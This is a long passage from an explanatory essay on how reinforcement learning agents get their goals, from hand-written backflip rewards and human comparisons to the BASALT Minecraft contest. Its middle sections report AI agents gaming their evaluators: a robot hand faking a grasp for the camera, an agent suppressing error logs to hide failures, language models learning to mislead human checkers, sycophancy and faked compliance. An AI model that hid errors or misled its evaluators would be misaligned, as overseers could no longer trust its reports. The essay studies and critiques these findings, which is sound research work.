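As Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge, the agent trained on the points unsurprisingly got the most of them. Oddly, though, two agents with the same number of flips differ almost sixfold in points. Two backward turns should earn about the same without the bracketed term. If the reward is the one in the footnote, most of the gap must come from what that term measures, or from turning back and forth without completing a flip. The points are a proxy, and an agent can raise them a great deal without doing another flip.

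Nobody rated the flips for elegance, so the experiment doesn't show which was more elegant. The ratings also depended indirectly on the written reward, because the example video showed the agent trained on it. In a further test, Gandhi and colleagues replaced that video with a six-second YouTube video of a person doing a backflip. The Hopper learned to flip from it after 365 ratings, though the evidence is a series of still frames.

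A more direct test is to measure how often a person and a written reward agree on which of two clips is better. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* for a drone flying powerloops, which are vertical circles. Their written reward favours speed along a target circle and penalises jerky commands and leaving the circle's plane. The reward's designer then compared pairs of 1.25-second clips until there were 1,000 usable answers. Excluding ties, the designer's choices matched the reward on 60.7 percent of the pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

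Merk and colleagues see this as a fundamental limitation of hand-written rewards, because people judge a manoeuvre by qualities that are hard to code, such as smoothness and timing. The number seems too uncertain to support such a broad conclusion, since it comes from one person and the paper doesn't report how often that person would give the same answer twice. The person may also account for some of the disagreement. Merk and colleagues note that viewers can't see quantities such as the drone's energy use and that the camera angle affects their verdict.

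The agent trained on the written reward also flew the loop on a real 220-gram drone, as did the agents trained on synthetic and human comparisons. So a reward can rank four pairs in ten differently from its designer and still be good enough to train the manoeuvre. It may order two poor attempts differently from a person and still give its highest score to a flight that the person would accept.

In a second experiment, the drone learned a vertical figure-eight from human comparisons and also flew it in the real world. Nobody had written a reward for that task, so the result shows that comparisons can extend to a new manoeuvre without new code. It doesn't show that a written reward would have failed, because the paper reports no attempt to write one.

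The time people spend judging varies a lot. Collecting the 1,000 answers for the drone took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including the training. At the pace of the 2017 contractors, the 50 queries that Lee and colleagues used for the Hopper's backflip would take at most about four minutes to answer, though their paper gives only an upper limit of one hour for the human time. Both figures are below the two hours spent on the written reward function. But anyone can now copy that function and train a Hopper without answering any questions.

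### The code as a substitute for the person

Researchers have used the function in this way, including to test methods meant to replace written rewards. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) used the reward designed by Christiano and colleagues as a synthetic labeller for the Hopper's backflip, answering the preference questions in place of a person.

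Their method first learns to predict how the robot's body responds to motor commands, here from 5,000 simulated attempts. It can then generate imagined clips for comparison without running new attempts for each question. The labeller makes no mistakes, but it skips pairs whose total rewards are close, because people find those hard to compare.

Liu and colleagues conclude from an example flip that their method can teach behaviours for which a hand-crafted reward is difficult to design. The experiment doesn't support the part about difficulty, because all the answers came from a hand-crafted reward. It is a fair test of whether an agent can learn a goal from answers alone, and the agent learned enough of the goal to flip without seeing the reward function. The experiment can't show whether people would convey something that the code leaves out. Liu and colleagues list the lack of human answers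 as a limitation, and they give no success rate for the backflip.

In the illustration above, a roll at 7 radians per second earns 7.63, more than the high flip's 7.25. The labeller, unlike a person, would therefore choose the roll, and a method that learned the labeller's preferences perfectly would learn that preference too.

Kim and colleagues found a similar difference on other tasks when they compared human answers with those of labellers that used each task's standard reward. The two often disagreed. In one example, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal. The labeller preferred the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal, although it had flipped onto its back, while the person preferred the other clip.

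On the Hopper and Walker running tasks, the conventional reward model averaged 80 points with synthetic answers and 62 with human ones. This doesn't mean the human answers were worse, because Kim and colleagues scored the agents with the same standard reward that the synthetic labeller had consulted, which favours agents trained on its answers. Still, a method that looks good with a synthetic labeller may do noticeably worse with people.

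### Counting turns and stages

For their double backflip, two rotations in a single jump, Kim and colleagues answered the 300 queries themselves in three rounds, with 10,000 simulated steps between rounds. The clips lasted three seconds, twice as long as in 2017. An agent with the conventional reward model, whose output depends only on the present moment, failed to learn the double flip.

OpenAI's function has the same problem. At equal height and effort, two single flips earn as much as one double flip. Kim and colleagues present the double flip as a task whose reward is difficult to design, but their experiment shows only that a reward based on the present moment alone isn't enough. A programmer could add a counter that sums the rotation since take-off and resets on landing. They don't report trying this, so it remains open whether a written reward would have worked. The only evidence for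 the learned double flip is pictures and videos, which also show a triple flip.

Roboticists have written rewards that depend on what the robot has already done. *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots* (2024) divides each manoeuvre into stages with their own rewards and costs, and training has to keep the costs within limits. It defines a backflip as jumping backwards, rotating 360 degrees without touching the ground and landing on the feet in the initial pose. This definition includes what OpenAI's function leaves out. The paper applies its method to four-legged robots and humanoids, and it treats a sideways roll as a separate task with the stages stand, sit, half-roll, full-roll and recover.

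*Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots* (2025) uses five stages for a humanoid's backflip. It also adds a force that helps the robot during training, much as a gymnastics coach supports a beginner. Once the robot reaches 80 percent of its target for the skill, the reward also penalises relying on that force.

In both approaches, a person decides what the stages are and what counts as completing each one, instead of comparing clips. This is more work than writing OpenAI's five-line function, but it includes the landing in the task.

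### Language models as reward writers

Much of this writing no longer requires a programmer. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 a goal in ordinary words and a compact, Python-style description of the robot and its surroundings. GPT-4 wrote a reward function, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained an agent on it. If the code produced an error, GPT-4 received the error message and corrected the code.

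For the Hopper's backflip, GPT-4 got no example reward function and no human feedback. The trained agent succeeded in 100 out of 100 attempts, and in 99 out of 100 for a front flip. People judged only the finished agent: the authors watched the videos and agreed on a verdict for each attempt. The backflip result is stronger evidence of reliability than the 2017 video.

Xie and colleagues explain that they relied on human verdicts because no expert had written reward functions for these tasks. But OpenAI had published one for the backflip six years earlier. GPT-4's training text may well have included that page, so the result is weak evidence that a language model can invent a reward for a new acrobatic task. It is better evidence that a language model can save users time, because someone who can describe a backflip in a sentence may no longer have to spend two hours on the code.

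A sentence can be ambiguous, though. When Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot that lies down, they got one lying the wrong way up. A user who had seen the video but not the code explained which way the torso should face, and GPT-4 rewrote the function. *Eureka* (2023) describes a similar experiment with another system in which a language model writes and revises reward code. The model's first function for making a humanoid run fast rewarded forward speed, and a person then asked for a revision that would make the behaviour look like running. In both cases a person's judgement led to new code, as it did for Sony AI's racing agent, but here the language model wrote the code.

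The more recent *MimicAgent* (2026), by contrast, reports that rewards written by language models are brittle and often fail to follow instructions, particularly for unusual robots such as four-legged ones with wheels. Both findings can be true, because the Hopper is a simple and very well-known robot. *MimicAgent* also promotes an alternative, which is an incentive to stress the weaknesses of generated rewards. In this alternative, the language model writes code for the movement itself, specifying how the robot's body and feet should travel over time. *MimicAgent* argues that both people and language models find it far easier to describe a movement than to design a reward that leads to it.

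### Tracking a finished flip

Given such a reference movement, the reward only has to measure how closely the robot follows it. *UniLab* (2026), a system for training robots in simulation, does this for a flip by the G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Its reference is a clip of a 360-degree flip. For each feature of the movement that it tracks, the reward contains a term of the form

$$\exp(-e^2/\sigma^2)$$

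where *e* is the difference between the robot and the clip at that moment, and σ sets how strict the comparison is. A perfect match gives 1, an error equal to σ gives 0.37, and an error twice as large gives 0.02. The set-up also ends an attempt if the robot touches something with the wrong part of its body.

Nothing in this formula describes a flip. *UniLab* uses the same kind of reward for climbing a wall with 20 rungs, with a different clip and some changes to the weights. The programmer writes the reward only once because the clip determines the task. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), which teaches humanoids fast athletic movements from video, reuses a tracking reward from *BeyondMimic* (2025).

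*BeyondMimic* ran its tracking policies on a real G1, without external cameras to measure the robot's position. The movements included a side kick, a routine named after the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo and sections of recordings about three minutes long. No one has to compare the robot's attempts during this kind of training. A person decides beforehand which clip is worth copying, and any elegance in the result comes largely from whoever performed or designed the movement.

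This works best when the performer and the robot have similar bodies. A humanoid's arms, legs and torso correspond to those of a person recorded doing a flip, but the Hopper has one leg and no arms, so it isn't obvious which of its positions matches which frame of the YouTube video. Gandhi and colleagues used the 365 human ratings to match them. A related problem for four-legged robots is that, according to *MimicAgent*, their collections of recorded movements are orders of magnitude smaller than those for humanoids.

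## Where judgements helped and where they misled

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues taught agents two more new behaviours using comparisons alone, without a reference clip to show exactly how to move. The Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose standard task is to run, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons in less than an hour. The other behaviour came from Enduro, an Atari racing game that awards points for overtaking. The researchers instead wanted the car to stay level with the traffic. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, it did so almost exactly for a substantial part of the game.

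Changes in the background confused the Enduro agent. Its reward model took four successive 84-by-84-pixel frames as input and had to learn what "level with another car" looks like. The 1,300 answers it learned from may not have covered enough kinds of scenery. As with the backflip, the only evidence for either behaviour is the authors' own assessment and videos.

### Tests with a hidden reward

To measure performance, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward function. They hid the function from the agent, trained the agent on comparisons, and then used the hidden function to score the result. The comparisons came either from people, mostly contractors, or from a synthetic labeller.

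On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as a synthetic one. With 1,400 synthetic answers, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest this is because the learned reward also favours behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent is rewarded sooner.

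The seven Atari games were harder, and people answered 5,500 comparisons for them. The contractors first played the game for five minutes, and the researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward model couldn't use it. On Pong and BeamRider, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic answers matched or came close to agents trained the ordinary way. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic answers approached that level more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never reached it. Agents trained on human answers mostly did as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

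On two tasks, people did better than the synthetic labeller. One was Enduro, this time with the usual goal of overtaking. An agent that drives at random hardly ever passes a car, so it rarely earns a point and has little to learn from. The synthetic labeller has the same problem, because it rates two clips as equal when neither contains a point. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing a car. Agents trained on their answers did better than agents trained on the game's points with the researchers' usual type of algorithm, though a different algorithm, DQN, used only points and did about as well as the agents trained on people's answers.

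The other task was to make the Ant, a four-legged robot, walk. The instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright, then one whose centre was higher, and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. Their answers worked significantly better than synthetic ones. The task's own reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

The Ant result depended as much on the instructions as on the people who followed them. The instructions put posture before speed, and a programmer with the same idea could have tried a larger bonus for posture. Enduro is better evidence for human judgement, because people were told only to reward passing cars but also gave credit for getting close.

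### What the camera left out

OpenAI warns that the method works only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. In its example, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

In a flat video, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. The judges approved of what they took to be a grasp, the reward model learned to predict their approval, and training made the pose more common. Placing the hand between the camera and the object is presumably easier than grasping it, so training did little to push the agent towards a real grasp. The agent didn't need any notion of a camera or a viewer for this to happen. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

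Motor effort raises a similar problem. Christiano and colleagues stopped penalising it because viewers can't see it, which also means that viewers' answers couldn't depend on it. The reward model received the motor commands as input, so it could have learned to penalise effort if the answers had reflected it. On a real robot, effort uses energy and wears out parts, and an agent trained this way would not be penalised for wasting either.

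Accurate judgements can also mislead if they are all collected too early. In one ablation, the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The judgements were accurate because they came from a synthetic labeller that knew the true reward. But the reward model had captured only part of that reward, probably because an untrained player loses many points and scores few. A single later comparison between an endless rally and a winning shot would have corrected the model, but the researchers had stopped collecting comparisons.

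On Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, agents trained on human answers never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the short clips, which lasted 1.7 seconds, may have been confusing and hard to evaluate. A person had to work out what was happening in them, while a synthetic labeller could look up the points. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it with longer clips. They also list other possible reasons why human answers did worse on Atari games in general, including mistakes, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling.

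In Qbert and Pong, the judgements failed to convey the goal. The failure with the hand is more worrying, because the training worked as intended and the judges were satisfied. Training on judgements makes behaviour look better to the judge, but it improves the behaviour itself only as far as the judge can tell good behaviour from behaviour that merely looks good.

### When looking good and doing well come apart

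Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when the judge sees only part of the behaviour. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training on human judgements as Christiano and colleagues did. In their model, the judge sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the behaviour with the higher expected value under that belief. Write *s* for the actual course of events, *O(s)* for what the judge sees of it and *G(s)* for its true value. The value it appears to have is

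$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

where *B* is the probability the judge gives to each course of events *s′* that could explain the observations. If the reward model treats the judge's answers as if they were about *s* itself, it learns *G*<sub>obs</sub> instead of *G*.

In the main example, an agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, which adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The judge reads only a log, and the agent can run the installation with a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace. Hiding a failure subtracts one more point, because the judge would dislike it if they knew.

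The log mentions only the drivers whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. If the judge thinks these two explanations are equally likely, the log appears to be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the drivers | drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installed | both installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | drivers installed, then an error | −4 | −4 |
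| CUDA failed, error hidden | drivers installed | −5 | −2 |

If the installation succeeds half the time, trying it with errors visible is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and appears to the judge to be worth the same. Trying it with errors hidden is worth only 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training on the judge's answers therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors.

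A more suspicious judge would prevent this. Once the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six, a log that mentions only the drivers looks worse than a visible error. But suspicion can also lead training to select a worse policy. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten and the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90 percent. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, which earns 1 point, but the judge values it at −4.4. The judge correctly values trying the installation with errors visible at −2.5, so training selects that policy. The agent then attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the visible errors show the judge that it isn't hiding a failure.

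Lang and colleagues call the first outcome *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that if training on a partial view misses the best policy, the policy it selects must show at least one of them. The idea behind the proof is simple. Averaged over everything a policy does,

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

For the agent that hides errors, this is 4.5 = 3 + 1.5 − 0, where 1.5 is the judge's overestimate and 0 is its underestimate. If a policy looks better than the best one but is worth less, the judge must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

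The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same observations. The judge's beliefs also don't adapt to the agent. A judge who knew that this agent always suppressed errors would read the short log as a certain failure and value it at −5. Lang and colleagues show that if the judge knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would agree on average. Real judges fall between these two cases. They may eventually notice a trick, but their earlier answers remain in the training data.

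### Language models and their evaluators

The robot hand is a single anecdote and the CUDA agent is a toy example. The larger experiments use language models, which developers now commonly train on human comparisons of the models' answers.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. They asked people to check answers from before and after this training, without saying which was which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had the text, an argument from the model, and three minutes to choose between two answers. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

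The researchers used two reward models for the stories. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too little human data for programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
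|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific verdicts | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and those who checked programs spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

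On the stories, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent of the benchmark's tests but failed the student's first test.

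This looks like the robot hand case, with real people and careful measurement, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the training code left out information the model needed. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 for the model and left them out entirely for the reward models. According to a check with GPT-4o, about 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough of the story to settle the question.

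Under these conditions, the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could improve little besides the persuasiveness of the model's arguments. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

They then reran the version with general preferences using a newer model, full stories for both the model and its reward model, and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed around 50. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the newer model or the other changes must also have contributed.

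Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that it had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long text in the time they have. The paper doesn't mention this. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code.

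The human results therefore still hold for the models Wen and colleagues trained, but they provide little evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people. They fit Lang and colleagues' theory quite well. A reward model without access to the story can only reward how an argument sounds, and once it had access, correct answers became a good way to earn reward. Wen and colleagues had also found that training directly on correctness made the models more accurate and far less likely to mislead people.

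A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), measured empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) before and after RLHF. After training, evaluators gave more than 80 percent of answers the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48 percent increase. But on a benchmark called Marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language became substantially more common. The benchmark result measures wording, so it doesn't show how many people came to believe something false.

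*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) looked for a different behaviour, which it calls faking, where a model appears to comply with a harmful request but deliberately gives a useless answer. The paper compared publicly available models from before and after training on preferences. Faking was slightly less common afterwards, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. With only six checkpoints, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Comparisons of ordinary answers also give a model little reason to learn to fake.

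Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people uncritically, is more directly linked to judgements, because people may prefer answers that agree with them even when they can see the whole answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which this bias in the preference data carries over into a model's behaviour.

### Repairing the judgement

OpenAI's white lines are the simplest kind of repair because they just let the judge see more. But someone first had to notice that the hand wasn't holding anything. Wen and colleagues note that developers usually discover bad behaviour by looking at a few examples, which may fail when the behaviour misleads the developers too.

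Another approach leaves what the judge sees unchanged and changes what the reward model infers from the answers. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, explain it with the robot hand. If a person approves of a hand in front of a ball, and we know they believed it was holding the ball, then their approval is evidence that grasping is good, and training can credit grasping rather than the pose in the video.

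Lang and colleagues had compared ordinary training with training that accounts for the judge's beliefs. They did this in simulation, on their CUDA example and a similar one, with a synthetic judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four settings. Training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

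In the remaining failure, the agent hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the judge's answers determine only the average value of these two kinds of success. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with errors suppressed fits every answer, and an agent trained on it still hides its errors. More comparisons of the same logs can't rule out this reward function.

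Nobody knows exactly what a real judge believes. Lang and Forré suggest describing a judge's beliefs by a limited number of features, such as how firmly the hand seems to hold the ball, but there is no full list of the features a person uses. They therefore look for models of belief flexible enough to include the true one, and propose building them from the internal representations of large AI models. So far the proposal is theoretical.

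Wen and colleagues say judges can also get help from language models that write tests, criticise an answer or debate it, but they note that most studies of such help haven't tried it on subtle, misleading errors. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements from a partial view, which are easy to collect, with a few from a full view, which are harder to collect. They would also like judges to be able to ask the agent what it did, but how to get reliable answers is still unsolved.

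Attempts to detect misleading answers from a model's internal activity have gone badly so far. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity. It worked very well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

Some errors come from judges who have no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Part of that spread may come from people using the scale differently, a problem that comparisons would avoid. The paper recommends asking the same question again to find items with unstable answers. This would catch a judge who is guessing, but someone who watches the robot hand from the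 same angle will probably make the same mistake twice.

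## How BASALT set four Minecraft tasks without a reward

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on tasks whose reward functions they had hidden from the agent, and other researchers usually test such methods this way. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) object in their contest proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, that a method can look better in these tests than it is, because the agent may be able to learn what to do from the environment itself.

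One of their examples is the Hopper task. In 2018, Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent with a reward of log 2 (about 0.69) at every step, whatever it did. The agent still scored about 1,000 on the task's real reward, roughly a third of an expert agent's score.

A constant reward contains no information about hopping, but an attempt at the standard task ends when the robot falls over. At 0.69 per step, an agent that stays up for 500 steps collects about 347, while one that falls after 20 steps collects about 14. Training therefore favours staying up, which the real reward function also rewards. With a constant reward of −0.69, the same agent would learn to fall over as fast as it could. If every attempt lasted equally long, all behaviour would earn the same total and the agent would learn nothing, which is why Christiano and colleagues had removed such early endings from their robotics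 tasks.

Many Atari games contain similar hints, because a player who doesn't do what winning requires gets stuck or dies. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues found that agents driven only by curiosity, rewarded for reaching situations they can't yet predict, tend to get high scores in these games. Dying sends the player back to a familiar screen, so curiosity alone gives an agent a reason to avoid dying.

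A researcher who tests a new method on such tasks can't easily tell how much the agent learned from people and how much from the environment. Removing the episode endings helps with the Hopper, but these tasks still give an agent few things to do. Shah, who led the BASALT organisers, points out in his newsletter that a Pong player either hits the ball back or loses the point.

### Why Minecraft

According to Shah, a better test should use tasks for which it is hard to write a reward function, in an environment where an agent could pursue many other goals.

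Minecraft meets the second requirement well. A program generates its landscape of cubic blocks from a number called the *seed*. Players dig up blocks, build with them, keep animals and explore, and they largely choose for themselves which of these to do. An agent can therefore stay alive or seek out new scenery without building a house or fencing in two cows.

Minecraft also has practical advantages. YouTube has many videos of people playing it, researchers can easily hire experienced players, and organisers can keep making the tasks harder. Shah and his colleagues hoped that agents would eventually follow instructions on public servers and respect the customs of the players there.

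The environment still contains some hints about the tasks. For example, an agent that starts with a bucket of water and few other items is fairly likely to pour it out, even if it has learned nothing about waterfalls. But these hints weren't enough for an agent to do well by acting at random. The organisers included a random agent in 2022, and human judges placed it last on all four tasks. A curiosity-driven agent would have been a closer comparison to the Atari result, but the organisers don't report testing one.

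### The four tasks

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints the task descriptions exactly as competitors read them in 2022. The table summarises them, with the exact starting items taken from the documentation of MineRL, the software that runs the tasks.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Starting items | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
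| FindCave | Find a cave and end the attempt inside it | None | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then move to a place with a scenic view of it and end the attempt | A water bucket, 20 cobblestone blocks, a stone pickaxe and a stone shovel | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen next to a village house, with a gate and at least two animals of the same kind inside | 64 fences, 64 fence gates, a carrot, wheat and wheat seeds | 5 minutes |
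| BuildVillageHouse | Build a new house in the style of the village, then turn around slowly to show its walls and roof | 64 each of 28 materials and decorations, a stone axe and a stone pickaxe | 12 minutes |

The game runs at 20 steps per second, so three minutes are 3,600 steps and twelve minutes are 14,400. The cave task starts on a plain, the waterfall task in steep hills, and the other two in or near a village.

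Each task description includes conditions. In the cave task, the agent may not dig down from the surface. In the pen task, it may use only chickens, cows, pigs, sheep or rabbits, and it can lure them with the food it carries. It may also kill an animal of another kind that wanders into the pen.

The house has to stand in an appropriate place, such as next to the path through the village. Village styles vary with the landscape, and the agent gets materials for several kinds of village, so in the desert it has to choose sandstone rather than packed ice. The organisers were more interested in slight variations that keep the village's style than in exact copies of existing houses.

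In both village tasks, the agent must not harm the village. The organisers' examples of harm are taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. They also note that the agent may need to reshape the ground to make room for its own building. Whoever watches the video decides when reshaping the ground becomes damage.

A programmer would have to turn "don't harm the village" into a complete list of harms, while a judge can generalise from a few examples. The task description doesn't mention flooding, for instance, but few people would accept an animal pen from an agent that had flooded the neighbouring house. According to *Problem Statements*, a 2021 page on AIcrowd, the website that hosted the competition, the judges read the same descriptions as the competitors. The two groups could still interpret a phrase differently, but neither had a more detailed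 definition.

The organisers revised the descriptions between contests. In 2021, the text on AIcrowd's *CreateVillageAnimalPen* page required two animals of a single kind. The 2022 text required at least two, added the gate, ruled out a second kind of animal in the pen and permitted killing strays. These changes resemble the repairs to the Lego reward, but a gap in a description does less damage than a gap in a reward function because a judge who reads the description will usually guess the task's purpose.

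The agent has to decide when it has finished and signal that it is done. In 2021 it did this by throwing a snowball, which also counted as taking the picture of the waterfall. In 2022 it pressed the Escape key. An agent that walks through a cave and out the other side without giving the signal hasn't completed the cave task.

The picture and the tour of the house also help the judges, who watch a video of what the agent sees. In 2021, agents typically received a very low-resolution version of this view, while the judges watched it at normal resolution. But the judges can't look around, so if the agent never turns towards the back wall of its house, they can't tell whether it exists. The organisers therefore made showing the walls part of the task. The video can still miss damage outside the agent's view, such as water spreading behind it.

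### Any method, but no look inside the game

Competitors could train their agents however they liked. They could use the organisers' demonstrations, collect comparisons, program some of the behaviour by hand or write their own reward function. The main restriction was that they could not extract information from the Minecraft simulator beyond what it gives the agent.

According to AIcrowd's page, the agent did not receive information such as the distance to the nearest tree or a list of the blocks all around the player. It had to work such things out from the picture on the screen, as a person playing the game does.

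The ban also covered training. Without it, a competitor could train an agent to stay in the village by using the simulator's information about where the village is to reward the agent for being inside it, and the finished agent would need only the picture. Shah and colleagues' proposal explicitly forbids this. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* rules repeat that the ban applies to both training and testing code, but they allow hard-coded rules for moving the player and image recognition for detecting objects.

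This freedom was unusual. In MineRL Diamond, a related contest with a known reward function, agents have to obtain a diamond in Minecraft. AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* forbid competitors in the contest's research track to add hand-written rewards, for example for approaching objects that look like trees. The Diamond organisers wanted to compare learning algorithms, and an entrant who knows how to find a diamond could otherwise have written much of that knowledge into the reward.

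BASALT didn't need such a rule, because its organisers wanted the tasks solved by any means that would also be available outside a game. Writing a reward that produced good houses from the picture alone would have been a success. Shah and colleagues report in their retrospective that the 2021 competitors had hardly any questions about the rules, unlike those in other competitions.

To enforce the ban, the organisers read the training code of the top entries and ran it again. They first removed files larger than 30 megabytes, which might have contained a model trained elsewhere. The retraining was limited to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks together. The organisers would have disqualified an entry if the retrained agent had behaved very differently from the submitted one, but this didn't happen in 2021.

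The limits were also meant to keep the contest affordable and to encourage methods that use people's time well. Contractors would give the feedback during retraining, so a competitor's instructions had to be clear to someone who had never seen the method and no longer than ten pages.

### How much of the difficulty comes from the rule

The organisers justify the ban on the grounds that the real world has no simulator to query. This is a good reason, but the ban complicates the claim that the tasks have no reward function, because some of them might have one if competitors could use the information inside the game.

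A cave detector seems possible, because the simulator keeps track of every block. A program could check whether the agent is in a hollow with rock overhead and no daylight, and whether it dug its way in. When people played the tasks to provide demonstrations, the organisers' software recorded some similar information along with the video, namely the players' inventory, health and distances to objectives.

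The next table is a rough guess at how well such programs could work. Neither the proposal nor the two retrospectives report an attempt to write them.

| Task | What a program could probably check inside the game | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Whether the agent is underground and got there without digging | Where a dent in a hillside becomes a cave |
| MakeWaterfall | Whether the agent placed water and how far it falls | Whether the waterfall and the view are beautiful |
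| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Whether the fence is closed, which animals are inside, and whether any village blocks have changed | Whether a change to the ground harms the village |
| BuildVillageHouse | Whether the materials match and the village is intact | Whether the result looks like a house, fits the style and stands in a sensible place |

If this guess is right, the rule explains most of why the cave task is hard to reward, and much of why the pen task is. For the waterfall and the house, the difficulty it doesn't explain concerns the main point of the task. For example, a program could count a wall of sandstone blocks as matching a desert village even though the wall isn't a house.

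A reader of Shah's newsletter suggested breaking the tasks into parts and checking some of them automatically. Shah agreed that this was possible in Minecraft, but said the organisers wanted tasks for which nobody could automate the evaluation, because anyone who can do that can also automate the reward. He added that, because competitors were banned from accessing the game's internal state, the organisers could have used tasks that a program scores from that state. They considered this but didn't come up with tasks they liked as much.

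A programmer may be unable to write a reward because the goal is hard to define, as with a beautiful waterfall. Other goals are easy enough to define but hard to detect with the available sensors, which is mostly the problem with a cave in Minecraft. The cleaning robot from the beginning has both problems.

The rule still allows some rewards for detectable goals. A competitor could label thousands of screenshots by hand, train a network to recognise caves and reward the agent when the network recognises one. This method takes more work than reading the answer from the simulator, and the agent might find a dark corner that the network mistakes for a cave. Several teams did train such networks, though mainly to control their agents.

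Which obstacle a task presents matters little for comparing methods, because an agent outside a game would face both. It matters more when somebody cites BASALT as proof that people can't write rewards for everyday goals. The cave and pen tasks are weak evidence for that claim, because the organisers prohibited the most obvious way to write a reward for them.

### From two videos to a rating

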